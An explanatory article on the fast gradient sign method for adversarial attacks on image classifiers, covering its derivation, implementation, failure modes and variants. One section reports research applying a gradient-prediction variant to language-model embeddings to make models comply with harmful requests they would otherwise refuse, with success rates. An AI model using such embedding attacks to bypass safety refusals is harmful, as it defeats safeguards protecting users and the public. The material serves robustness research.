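# The fast gradient sign method: single-step attacks on image classifiers and the choice of perturbation size

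## What is a fast gradient sign attack?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into named classes, gives it the wrong label. The method raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, using one calculation on the classifier to choose the direction for each value. If the amount is small, the new picture looks to a person much like the old one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), researchers at Google, introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a faster replacement for a search that two of them had helped to develop a year earlier.

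### What the classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes this array as a block with a width, a height and a depth, where the depth holds the colour channels (usually red, green and blue) and each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 entries, and one from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. One step on the 0 to 255 scale is called a grey level. Researchers often divide every entry by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which makes a grey level 1/255, or about 0.0039. Papers report attack sizes on both scales, so the same attack may have size 8 in one paper and 0.031 in another.

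The classifier turns the array into one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. The probabilities for a given array depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often millions) that training sets.

The loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61.

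Training and attacking both use the slope of this loss. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change form the weight gradient, and the training program moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute how much the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. These rates form the input gradient, which has one entry for every number in the image. A positive entry means that raising that pixel value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it slightly would.

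### What counts as an attack

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err, although to a human it still resembles a valid input. The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, an array of the same shape that holds the change to every pixel value. FGSM measures the size of a perturbation by the max norm, written L∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit on this size is written ε (epsilon).

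A limit on the max norm lets an attacker change the whole image, provided that no part of it changes much. For example, changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image by 10 grey levels gives a perturbation with a max norm of 10, while changing all 3,072 values by 2 grey levels each gives a max norm of only 2. Measured by L2, the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, the second perturbation is larger, at about 111 compared with 10.

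Attackers also differ in what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, but says the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst case. FGSM is a white-box attack because backpropagation requires the model's weights, though it doesn't use the training data. An attacker who lacks the weights can still compute a perturbation on another model and try it on the target.

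### From a slow search to one formula

Researchers showed as early as 2004 that small changes could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. NIST credits two groups with independently finding an effective gradient-based method in 2013. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and produced them for deep image classifiers.

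Their method starts from an image x and a wrong label l of the attacker's choosing. The aim is the smallest perturbation r, in L2 distance, for which the network gives x + r the label l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. That problem is in general too hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum in its place:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises distortion, and the second falls as the probability of the wrong label rises. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that works towards a minimum through many successive improvements. The constant c sets the weight given to distortion. The right weight isn't known in advance, so the minimisation has to be repeated with different values of c. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the aim is to find the value that gives the adversarial example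 closest to the original.

The attack by Szegedy and colleagues worked on every image they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier, they published a randomly chosen set of correctly labelled pictures, each beside an altered copy that the network labelled "ostrich". The distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, which is less than two grey levels. The direction of the change evidently mattered much more than its size, because random noise did far less harm. When they added so much noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for that particular model, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

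The drawback was the computing time. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested training networks on adversarial examples to improve them, but, as Goodfellow and colleagues remarked, running an expensive optimisation inside every step of training was not practical. Their own method has no search in it. They treated the loss as if it changed along a straight line close to the image, and under that assumption the most damaging perturbation within a size limit has a simple form:

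perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image and y its true label. The term ∇ₓ J is the input gradient, and the sign function replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is zero). The attack multiplies these signs by the size limit and adds the result to the image.

Suppose three pixel values are 120, 64 and 200, the matching entries of the input gradient are −0.003, 0.0001 and 0.02, and the size limit is 2 grey levels. The attack changes the pixel values to 118, 66 and 202. The second and third values move by the same amount, although the loss is 200 times as sensitive to the third. If a value leaves the valid range, the program clips it, for example from 256 to 255.

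FGSM needs one call to backpropagation, according to Kurakin and colleagues, who called it simply the "fast" method. It is faster than the L-BFGS search and also has a different aim. The search looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a particular wrong label, whereas FGSM applies a perturbation of fixed size in one step, moving the image away from its true label without choosing a wrong one. As Wiyatno and colleagues point out, FGSM does not try to minimize the perturbation, so it may change an image more than is needed to cause an error.

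### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known example of the method comes from the 2014 paper. GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs from the large ImageNet collection, labelled a picture of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the signs of the input gradient for that picture, multiplied them by 0.007 and added the result to the picture. The new picture looks the same as the original on the page, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, since a probability of 99.3% for gibbon leaves at most 0.7% for panda.

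Between the two pandas, the figure shows the sign pattern by itself as coloured speckle, with the contrast turned up to make it visible. GoogLeNet labelled the speckle "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. It produced the label "gibbon" only when the perturbation was added to the panda, so the perturbation is not a faint image of a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues state that the perturbation size, 0.007, matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers, which is one grey level on the network's own scale. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the perturbation was smaller still, too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store. If that is right, saving the panda image that fooled GoogLeNet in that format would have erased the perturbation.

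### The first error rates

To measure how often the attack succeeds, Goodfellow and colleagues ran it on whole test sets. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they set the size limit at 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. This is far larger than the change to the panda, but they argued that it was acceptable because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. A softmax classifier, the simplest kind, computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. It misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Without any attack, a maxout network in the same paper misclassified only 0.94% of test digits.

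A logistic regression model, which is a softmax classifier for two classes, learned to tell threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate. The attack raised that rate to 99% at the same size limit. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network, a version suited to photographs, misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at a size limit of 0.1 and gave the incorrect labels an average probability of 96.6%. That limit applies to images rescaled during preprocessing, so it does not translate directly into grey levels.

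Discarding the model's unsure answers to catch attacks would have missed most of the errors, because average confidence was above 96% for both maxout networks. These results date from 2014 and come from small images and models that nobody had trained to resist the attack. They established that the formula worked, but they are not estimates of how a present-day classifier would fare.

Researchers now usually report accuracy instead of error rate. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack with a specified limit on perturbation size. The softmax classifier's 99.9% error rate against FGSM at 0.25 is therefore a robust accuracy of 0.1%.

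### A candidate, not a guaranteed error

FGSM is designed to raise the loss, which does not ensure that the image is misclassified. TensorFlow's programming tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* describes the goal of the attack as ensuring misclassification, but the loss can rise considerably before the label changes. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.51, and the label stays the same. The straight-line assumption may also fail for a particular image, in which case the step may raise the loss less than the formula implies, or not at all.

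FGSM produces a candidate, and only running the classifier on it will show whether it is an adversarial example. Kurakin and colleagues say that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, although for convenience they call every image they generate "adversarial", including the failures. In a recent classroom-scale experiment, reported in *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network on MNIST to a clean accuracy of 98.63% and attacked it with FGSM at a size limit of 0.15. The attack changed the network's label for one seven from a correct "7" at 99.86% confidence to a "1" at 70.69%, but the network still classified 60.20% of the altered digits correctly.

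Researchers today use FGSM mainly as a quick first test and as a component of training. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) runs it alongside two stronger attacks and treats it as a minimum standard, since a model that fails against it cannot count as robust. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods for training resistant models with little computation, many of which generate their training examples with a variant of FGSM's single step.

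## How is the perturbation computed, and why from the sign of the gradient?

An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most ε wants the change that raises the loss most. Finding that change exactly is NP-hard for a neural network, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*). FGSM instead maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, a problem whose exact solution takes only a few lines to derive.

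### Deriving the sign step

Let x be the image, δ the perturbation and g the input gradient at x, with entries δᵢ and gᵢ for pixel value i. The first-order approximation treats the effect of each pixel change as proportional to the size of the change, and adds the effects up:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The sum of products, written g·δ, is the predicted increase in loss. The attacker cannot change J(x), so they choose δ to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε.

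The max norm makes this easy because it limits each pixel value separately. A large change to one pixel uses up nothing that another pixel could have had, so the attacker can choose every δᵢ on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the product gᵢδᵢ grows with δᵢ, and the best choice is +ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is −ε. The product equals ε|gᵢ| in both cases, which gives the whole solution:

δ = ε · sign(g)

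predicted gain = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient. The size of gᵢ determines how much pixel i contributes to the gain, but not how far the pixel should move. Even a pixel with very little influence adds something, so under the max norm it should move by the full amount allowed. When gᵢ is exactly zero, the product is zero for any perturbation, so *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) treats every value within the limit as equally good. FGSM leaves such a pixel unchanged.

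How close the sign step comes to the best possible perturbation depends on how accurate the linear approximation is. For a smooth loss, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step increases the loss by the largest possible amount, up to an error of order ε². Halving ε therefore halves the predicted increase but reduces the error to roughly a quarter. The result applies to very small ε, and whether 8 grey levels is small enough for a particular network depends on how quickly its gradient changes from one point to the next.

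### When the step is exactly right

For some models, such as the logistic regression example used by Goodfellow and colleagues, the sign step is the optimal perturbation. The loss in logistic regression always rises as the linear score, w·x + b, moves towards the wrong side, so the best attack shifts the score as far as it can in that direction. The sign step does this, shifting the score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the model separates 3s from 7s, every 3 receives the same perturbation and every 7 receives its negative. The predicted increase in loss is still only approximate, because the loss is a curved function of the score. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) proves the same result for its linear models and notes that taking several steps is pointless there, because one step already solves the problem.

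A neural network's input gradient varies from one input to another. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM is still guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation if the input gradient is constant everywhere within the size limit around the image. They call such a loss locally linear. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, so local linearity is best understood as the degree to which the input gradient stays constant throughout that region.

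It is enough for the attack that no entry of the gradient changes sign within the limit, even if the gradient is not constant. The loss then never falls as each pixel moves towards its chosen end of the range. Logistic regression meets this condition, although the length of its gradient changes from point to point.

Researchers measure local linearity in at least two ways. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compute the gradient at the image and again at a random point within the limit, take the cosine of the angle between the two, and average over many images. They call the result gradient alignment. It is 1 for a locally linear loss and close to 0 when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, look for the worst failure of the straight-line approximation instead:

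γ(ε, x) = the largest value of |J(x + δ) − J(x) − g·δ| for any δ within the limit

The second measure, γ, limits how far FGSM can fall short of the best attack. The sign step raises the loss by at least the predicted amount minus γ, and no perturbation within the limit can raise it by more than the predicted amount plus γ, so the shortfall is at most 2γ. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 grey levels, Qin and colleagues found that γ was on the order of 0.1 for networks they had trained against attacks of four or more steps, and on the order of 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two. For comparison, the loss is 0.69 when a network gives the correct class a probability of 50%. A γ of 0.1 is therefore small enough to keep FGSM close to the best attack, while a γ of 10 gives practically no guarantee.

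### Three pixels and three limits

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, with input gradient g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). The sign step is (ε, −ε, ε), and its predicted gain is 0.5ε + 0.2ε + 0.1ε = 0.8ε.

Although the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, a step along it has a smaller predicted gain than the sign step under the same limit on every pixel. Scaling g until its largest entry equals ε gives the step (ε, −0.4ε, 0.2ε). Its predicted gain is only 0.6ε, because two of the pixels change by less than ε.

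If the attacker measures size by Euclidean length, a step along the gradient has a larger predicted gain than a sign step of the same length. The sign step has length √3 · ε, or about 1.73ε. A step of that length along the gradient is (1.58ε, −0.63ε, 0.32ε), with a predicted gain of about 0.95ε. But it changes one pixel by 1.58ε, which breaks the max-norm limit.

The best step changes again when the limit is on the L1 norm, the total size of all the changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) derives the best step for all three norms and sets each limit equal to the size of the sign step in that norm. Under the L1 limit, the attacker changes the most influential pixel first and moves on to the next only when the first has reached the end of its range.

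| Limit on the perturbation | Best step for g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) | Predicted gain | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change at most ε (max norm) | (ε, −ε, ε) | 0.8ε | ε |
| Euclidean length at most 1.73ε (L2) | (1.58ε, −0.63ε, 0.32ε) | 0.95ε | 1.58ε |
| Sum of changes at most 3ε (L1) | (3ε, 0, 0) | 1.5ε | 3ε |

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it measures perturbations by the max norm. The gains in the table don't show that one attack is stronger than another in general, since each step is the best one under a different constraint.

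In a real image, the difference between the sign step and the scaled gradient can be much larger than in this example. If the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has one entry of size 10 and 3,071 entries of size 1, the sign step has a predicted gain of 3,081ε. The raw gradient, scaled so that its largest entry equals ε, changes all but one of the pixel values by only a tenth of ε, and its predicted gain is about 317ε. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which the signed gradient clearly outperformed the raw gradient in one-step attacks.

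Taking the sign discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, so the step no longer points in the steepest direction. In the three-pixel example, the two directions are about 32.5 degrees apart. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes this as a drawback when the perturbation has to work on a different model. On the model that supplied the gradient, the sign step is still the best first-order choice under a max-norm limit.

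### The procedure

An implementation of FGSM follows the formula closely:

1. The program runs the image through the network, which is called the forward pass, and obtains a probability for each class.
2. It computes the loss from those probabilities and the true label.
3. It runs backpropagation from the loss down to the pixels, which is called the backward pass, and obtains the input gradient.
4. It replaces each entry of the gradient by its sign and multiplies by ε.
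5. It adds the result to the image.
6. It clips any value that has left the valid range.
7. It rounds every value to a whole grey level, if the attacker wants to save the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file.

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, carries out the first six steps on MNIST digits and omits the rounding. The program skips digits that the network already misclassifies, and it runs the network again on each altered digit to check whether the label has changed. It also switches off dropout, a training technique that disables network units at random. With dropout on, the gradient would be computed for a network with some of its units randomly disabled.

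Many networks expect normalised images, and for this one each pixel value is normalised by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081. Inkawhich computes the gradient on the normalised values but converts the image back to the 0 to 1 scale before adding the perturbation. The gradient needs no conversion because dividing by a positive number does not change its sign. It is easy to forget to convert the image, and a perturbation of 0.1 would then change pixel values by only about 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale.

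The method is fast. The tutorial's script went through 10,000 test digits at each of seven perturbation size limits (one of them zero), one image at a time, in 2 minutes and 33 seconds.

### What clipping, rounding and zero gradients do

Clipping reduces the gain, but the step remains optimal. Suppose a pixel has value 254 and a positive gradient entry, and the limit is 8 grey levels. The pixel can rise by only 1, so it contributes an eighth of what the formula predicts, but no permitted change would contribute more. The same argument holds for every pixel, so the clipped step still maximizes the linear approximation of the loss among valid images within the limit. The gain can shrink considerably on MNIST's black-and-white digits, since a pixel at 0 with a negative gradient entry cannot move.

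Rounding has no effect if ε is a whole number of grey levels, because the original values are also whole numbers. If ε is 0.4, rounding to the nearest integer restores the original image. If ε is 0.6, it turns every change into a full grey level, which exceeds ε. Dropping the decimals in that case would remove the increases but enlarge the decreases. A pixel raised from 64 to 64.6 would return to 64, while one lowered from 120 to 119.4 would become 119.

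Rounding hardly matters for large perturbations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that it rarely affects the success of the fast gradient sign attack at a limit of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. It has more effect on attacks that search for the smallest effective change, since they stop just past the boundary between two classes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding sometimes pushes such images back into the true class. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each fractional value up or down, so that rounding helps the attack. Applied to FGSM, this could take a pixel past the limit, for example by turning a change of 2.3 grey levels into 3.

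Zero gradients are more serious, and they come from the form of the cross-entropy loss. If z is a class's raw score before softmax, p its probability and y the true class, the input gradient is a sum over all the wrong classes k:

g = sum of pₖ · ∇ₓ(zₖ − z_y)

The gradient g moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability, so FGSM mostly pushes the image towards the most likely wrong classes. If the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right class, the wrong probabilities are tiny, and so is g. The sign function still turns a tiny entry into a full step of ε, unless the entry is too small for the computer to store. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes zero. If every wrong probability becomes zero, the whole gradient does too, and FGSM returns the original image.

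*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents this in networks that read ballots by distinguishing filled-in bubbles from empty ones. The researchers ran a multi-step attack on 500 correctly classified marks and 500 correctly classified blanks, and checked the gradient at each step. On ResNet-20, a network trained on clear-cut bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. On a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 marks but for none of the blanks, where the wrong class still had an average probability of about 10⁻²¹. FGSM takes only one step, so it would have had no direction to follow on the images with zero gradients. When ResNet-20 was trained on a set that also included ambiguous marks, the number of images with zero gradients at the first step fell from 1,000 to 179.

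Such a failure is not evidence that the classifier is resistant to attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* overcame it by computing the gradient from a loss based on differences between raw scores. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸ because the two highest scores were far apart. That paper recommends dividing the scores by a constant greater than 1 before computing the loss, or targeting the second most likely class.

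A nonzero gradient can still be unreliable if it is small enough for rounding errors to flip some of its signs. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive an upper bound on the error relative to the size of the gradient. They reduce this error by dividing the scores by the gap between the top two and multiplying by a factor chosen to minimize the bound.

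### Other attacks with a single step

Several variants still compute the gradient only once but change either the label in the loss or how they scale the gradient. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares some of them on ImageNet.

The simplest variant puts the network's own prediction in place of the true label:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_predicted))

Using the predicted label instead of the true one gives the same perturbation as FGSM when the network classifies the image correctly. When the network is wrong, the step moves away from the wrong label and may correct the error. Kurakin and colleagues still recommend the predicted label for evaluating models, because a model trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation. An attacker who doesn't know the true label can also use this variant.

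A targeted step moves towards a class of the attacker's choosing:

x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_target))

The sign in front of ε is now negative because the attacker wants to lower the loss for the target label. With two classes, this is the same step as FGSM, since moving away from one class means moving towards the other. With more classes, the attacker can pick the target at random or use the class with the lowest predicted probability. A targeted step also avoids the vanishing gradient described above. When the network is certain of the true class, the loss for any other label is large and usually has a usable gradient, which is why aiming at the second most likely class works.

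On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with a clean accuracy of 78.4%, one step towards the least likely class left between 27% and 31% of images correctly classified at perturbation limits from 2 to 16 grey levels. Kurakin and colleagues reported error rates of 63% to 69% for FGSM over a slightly wider range of limits, or an accuracy of 31% to 37%. The step towards the least likely class also lowers the score of the true class, and these figures count any wrong label as a success, so the attack can succeed without reaching its target, which is presumably the hardest class to reach.

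Other variants drop the sign and normalise the gradient:

L2: x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Max norm: x + ε · g / ‖g‖∞

Here ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient and ‖g‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value. The L2 version is the best step under a Euclidean limit, and Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it the fast gradient method (FGM) in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*. The max-norm version is the scaled raw gradient that gained 0.6ε in the three-pixel example. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 step of length ε is about 1/55 as long as a sign step with limit ε, so comparing them fairly requires multiplying the L2 step's length by √3,072.

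The step can also start from a random point within the perturbation limit, a variant used mainly in training. Repeating the step with a smaller size produces the multi-step attacks.

### Predicting the gradient without a backward pass

The backward pass is the most expensive part of FGSM on a large model. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove it by estimating the gradient from numbers that the forward pass produces anyway. They take the hidden state h, the list of values at an intermediate layer of the network, and apply a linear formula:

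predicted gradient = A · h + b

The attack then uses the signs of the prediction in place of the real gradient's signs. To find A and b, the researchers compute true gradients for a set of training examples and fit the formula to them by linear regression. During the attack, the program can stop at the intermediate layer, so it doesn't even need a complete forward pass.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on language models rather than image classifiers. A language model converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which an attacker can shift slightly, just like pixel values. The researchers tried to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, using requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. They mainly measured how many attacks succeeded per second of computing time.

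| Model | Success rate, true gradient | Success rate, predicted gradient | Successes per second, true gradient | Successes per second, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | about 1.5 | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |

For Qwen3-4B this is an increase of 532% in successes per second. The success rate fell by almost half, but the prediction method makes about twelve times as many attempts per second on that model. It therefore suits someone who needs many adversarial examples quickly, for instance to train a model, more than someone who wants to break one particular input. It did much worse on JailbreakBench, a smaller collection. With 50 requests for each model, the success rate fell from 22% to 4% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 6% to zero on the other two models.

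The attacker must also fit the formula before the first attack. In a controlled test on Qwen2.5-3B with the L2 version of the step, fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the faster attack saved that much time over roughly 1,300 to 2,100 examples. The researchers note that a new model, goal or kind of request may require a new fit.

In the same test, when the researchers fitted and tested the formula on HarmBench, the predicted and true gradients had the same sign in 61% of entries, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors fell equally on large and small entries, a sign step with that accuracy would achieve only 22% of the gain predicted for true FGSM, because the 39% of wrong signs would cancel most of the benefit of the right ones. However, sign agreement was a poor predictor of attack success. A formula fitted on JailbreakBench matched only 59.4% of the true signs on HarmBench,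 yet its attacks succeeded on 20.7% of requests, compared with 12.6% for the formula fitted on HarmBench and 6.1% for the true gradient.

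## Why do many tiny pixel changes alter the answer?

Changing every pixel by 2 grey levels can alter a classifier's label, even though the same change to one pixel has practically no effect. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that each small change moves the classifier's score slightly, and the sign step makes the changes to thousands of pixel values all move it in the same direction, so their effects add up. Researchers call this the linear explanation because the argument is exact for a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its pixels. Later researchers have mostly accepted the arithmetic and disputed how much it explains.

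### Adding up small changes

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, x the image and δ the perturbation, the new score is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

The perturbation therefore moves the score by w·δ, whatever the image shows. In a sign step, each of the n pixel values contributes ε times the size of its weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the total is

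change in score = εmn

The max norm of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, so an attacker with twice as many pixels can move the score twice as far, provided the weights are as large as before. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after hiding messages in ordinary-looking pictures. The model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even when much stronger patterns are present.

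A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. Suppose a two-class logistic regression model gives each value a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, and the attack can change each value by up to 2 grey levels, or 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change moves the score by less than 0.000008, but together they can move it by 1.18. If the model starts with a score of 0.85, which is a probability of 70%, the attack lowers the score to −0.33, or 42%, and the label changes.

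### Random noise of the same size

Now suppose the attacker picks plus or minus for each pixel value by tossing a coin. The perturbation has the same max norm and the same Euclidean length as before, but most of the contributions cancel. The average change in the score is zero. For weights of equal magnitude, its typical size (the standard deviation) is

typical change in score = εm√n

In the example this is 0.003, enough to move the probability from 70% to 70.06% or 69.94%. The sign step is √n times as effective as random signs, or about 388 times for this image. To match it with random signs, the attacker would have to change each value by 776 grey levels, but the scale has only 256.

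| Image | Pixel values (n) | Sign step compared with random signs (√n) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 times |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55 times |
| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 388 times |

These ratios are upper limits. With unequal weights, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length. It falls to about 310 for the largest image if the weights follow a bell curve, and to 1 if a single pixel carries all the weight. The attack's advantage therefore depends on the classifier spreading its weights over many pixels.

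On average, random noise has no component along any particular direction, which explains why it did so little harm in the 2013 experiments, even when it left digits hardly readable. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested random noise as a control, training a maxout network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for one trained without noise. With noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε, the error rate was 90.4%. Training on noise gave so little protection because most of the noisy images were no harder to classify than the originals.

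### From a weighted sum to a neural network

Logistic regression is the cleanest test of the explanation because it has no hidden layers and the sign step is exactly the best attack. Its 99% error rate on attacked threes and sevens shows that a classifier can be vulnerable without being deep or complex. Researchers had previously suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear, with countless tiny pockets of error scattered among possible images like the rational numbers among the real numbers.

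Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks are nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. As long as a perturbation doesn't switch any of these units on or off, each class score before softmax is a weighted sum of the pixels, with the score's gradient as the weights.

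"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots a maxout network's score for each digit as an MNIST image of a 4 is moved by varying amounts along the direction of the sign step. The ten lines are visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong labels persist over a wide range of step sizes. If errors occurred only in tiny pockets, a longer step would have moved the image past them. However, the plot covers only one image and one network.

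In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods. They then attacked the networks in many small steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range (1.3 grey levels). The average size of a network's input gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. So for changes this small, the linear part of the loss accounts for most of the damage. With a larger limit, the gradient can change more between the original image and the altered one.

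A classifier that behaves very differently from a weighted sum should respond differently to the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares an image with a stored centre for each class. Its confidence falls as the image moves away from the centre, whereas a linear score keeps rising the further the image moves in the right direction. On MNIST at a size limit of 0.25, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network had been 97.6% confident in its mistakes.

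The same contrast appeared when 10,000 images of random noise replaced the digits. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of these images, a softmax classifier did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network did so for none.

The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, so it was resistant only in that its confidence was low when it was wrong. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions that were nonlinear enough to resist the attack and also had a low error rate. The results fit the linear explanation, but the RBF network is too weak a classifier to show that a less linear network would be both accurate and resistant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that later classifiers with less linear behaviour were no more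 robust, and that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the errors come from flaws specific to each network, which would cancel out if several networks' predictions were combined. They combined twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points, and an attack on the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

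### Does a larger image make a classifier easier to fool?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the growth of εmn with the number of pixels n does not by itself make larger images more vulnerable. The formula gives the perturbation's effect, w·δ, but leaves out the original score, w·x. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, both terms grow in proportion to n, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to the score it has to overcome.

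Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and adding a little noise. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as possible. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, both perturbations come to about 0.16 per pixel, or roughly 40 grey levels, so having 51 times as many pixels barely helped the attacker.

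They also built two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image was 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The linear classifier, a support vector machine, learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change the label, a sign step would have to shift the right half by about 128 grey levels, to mid-grey, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. Linearity and high dimension (here 10,000) are therefore not enough together to make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples.

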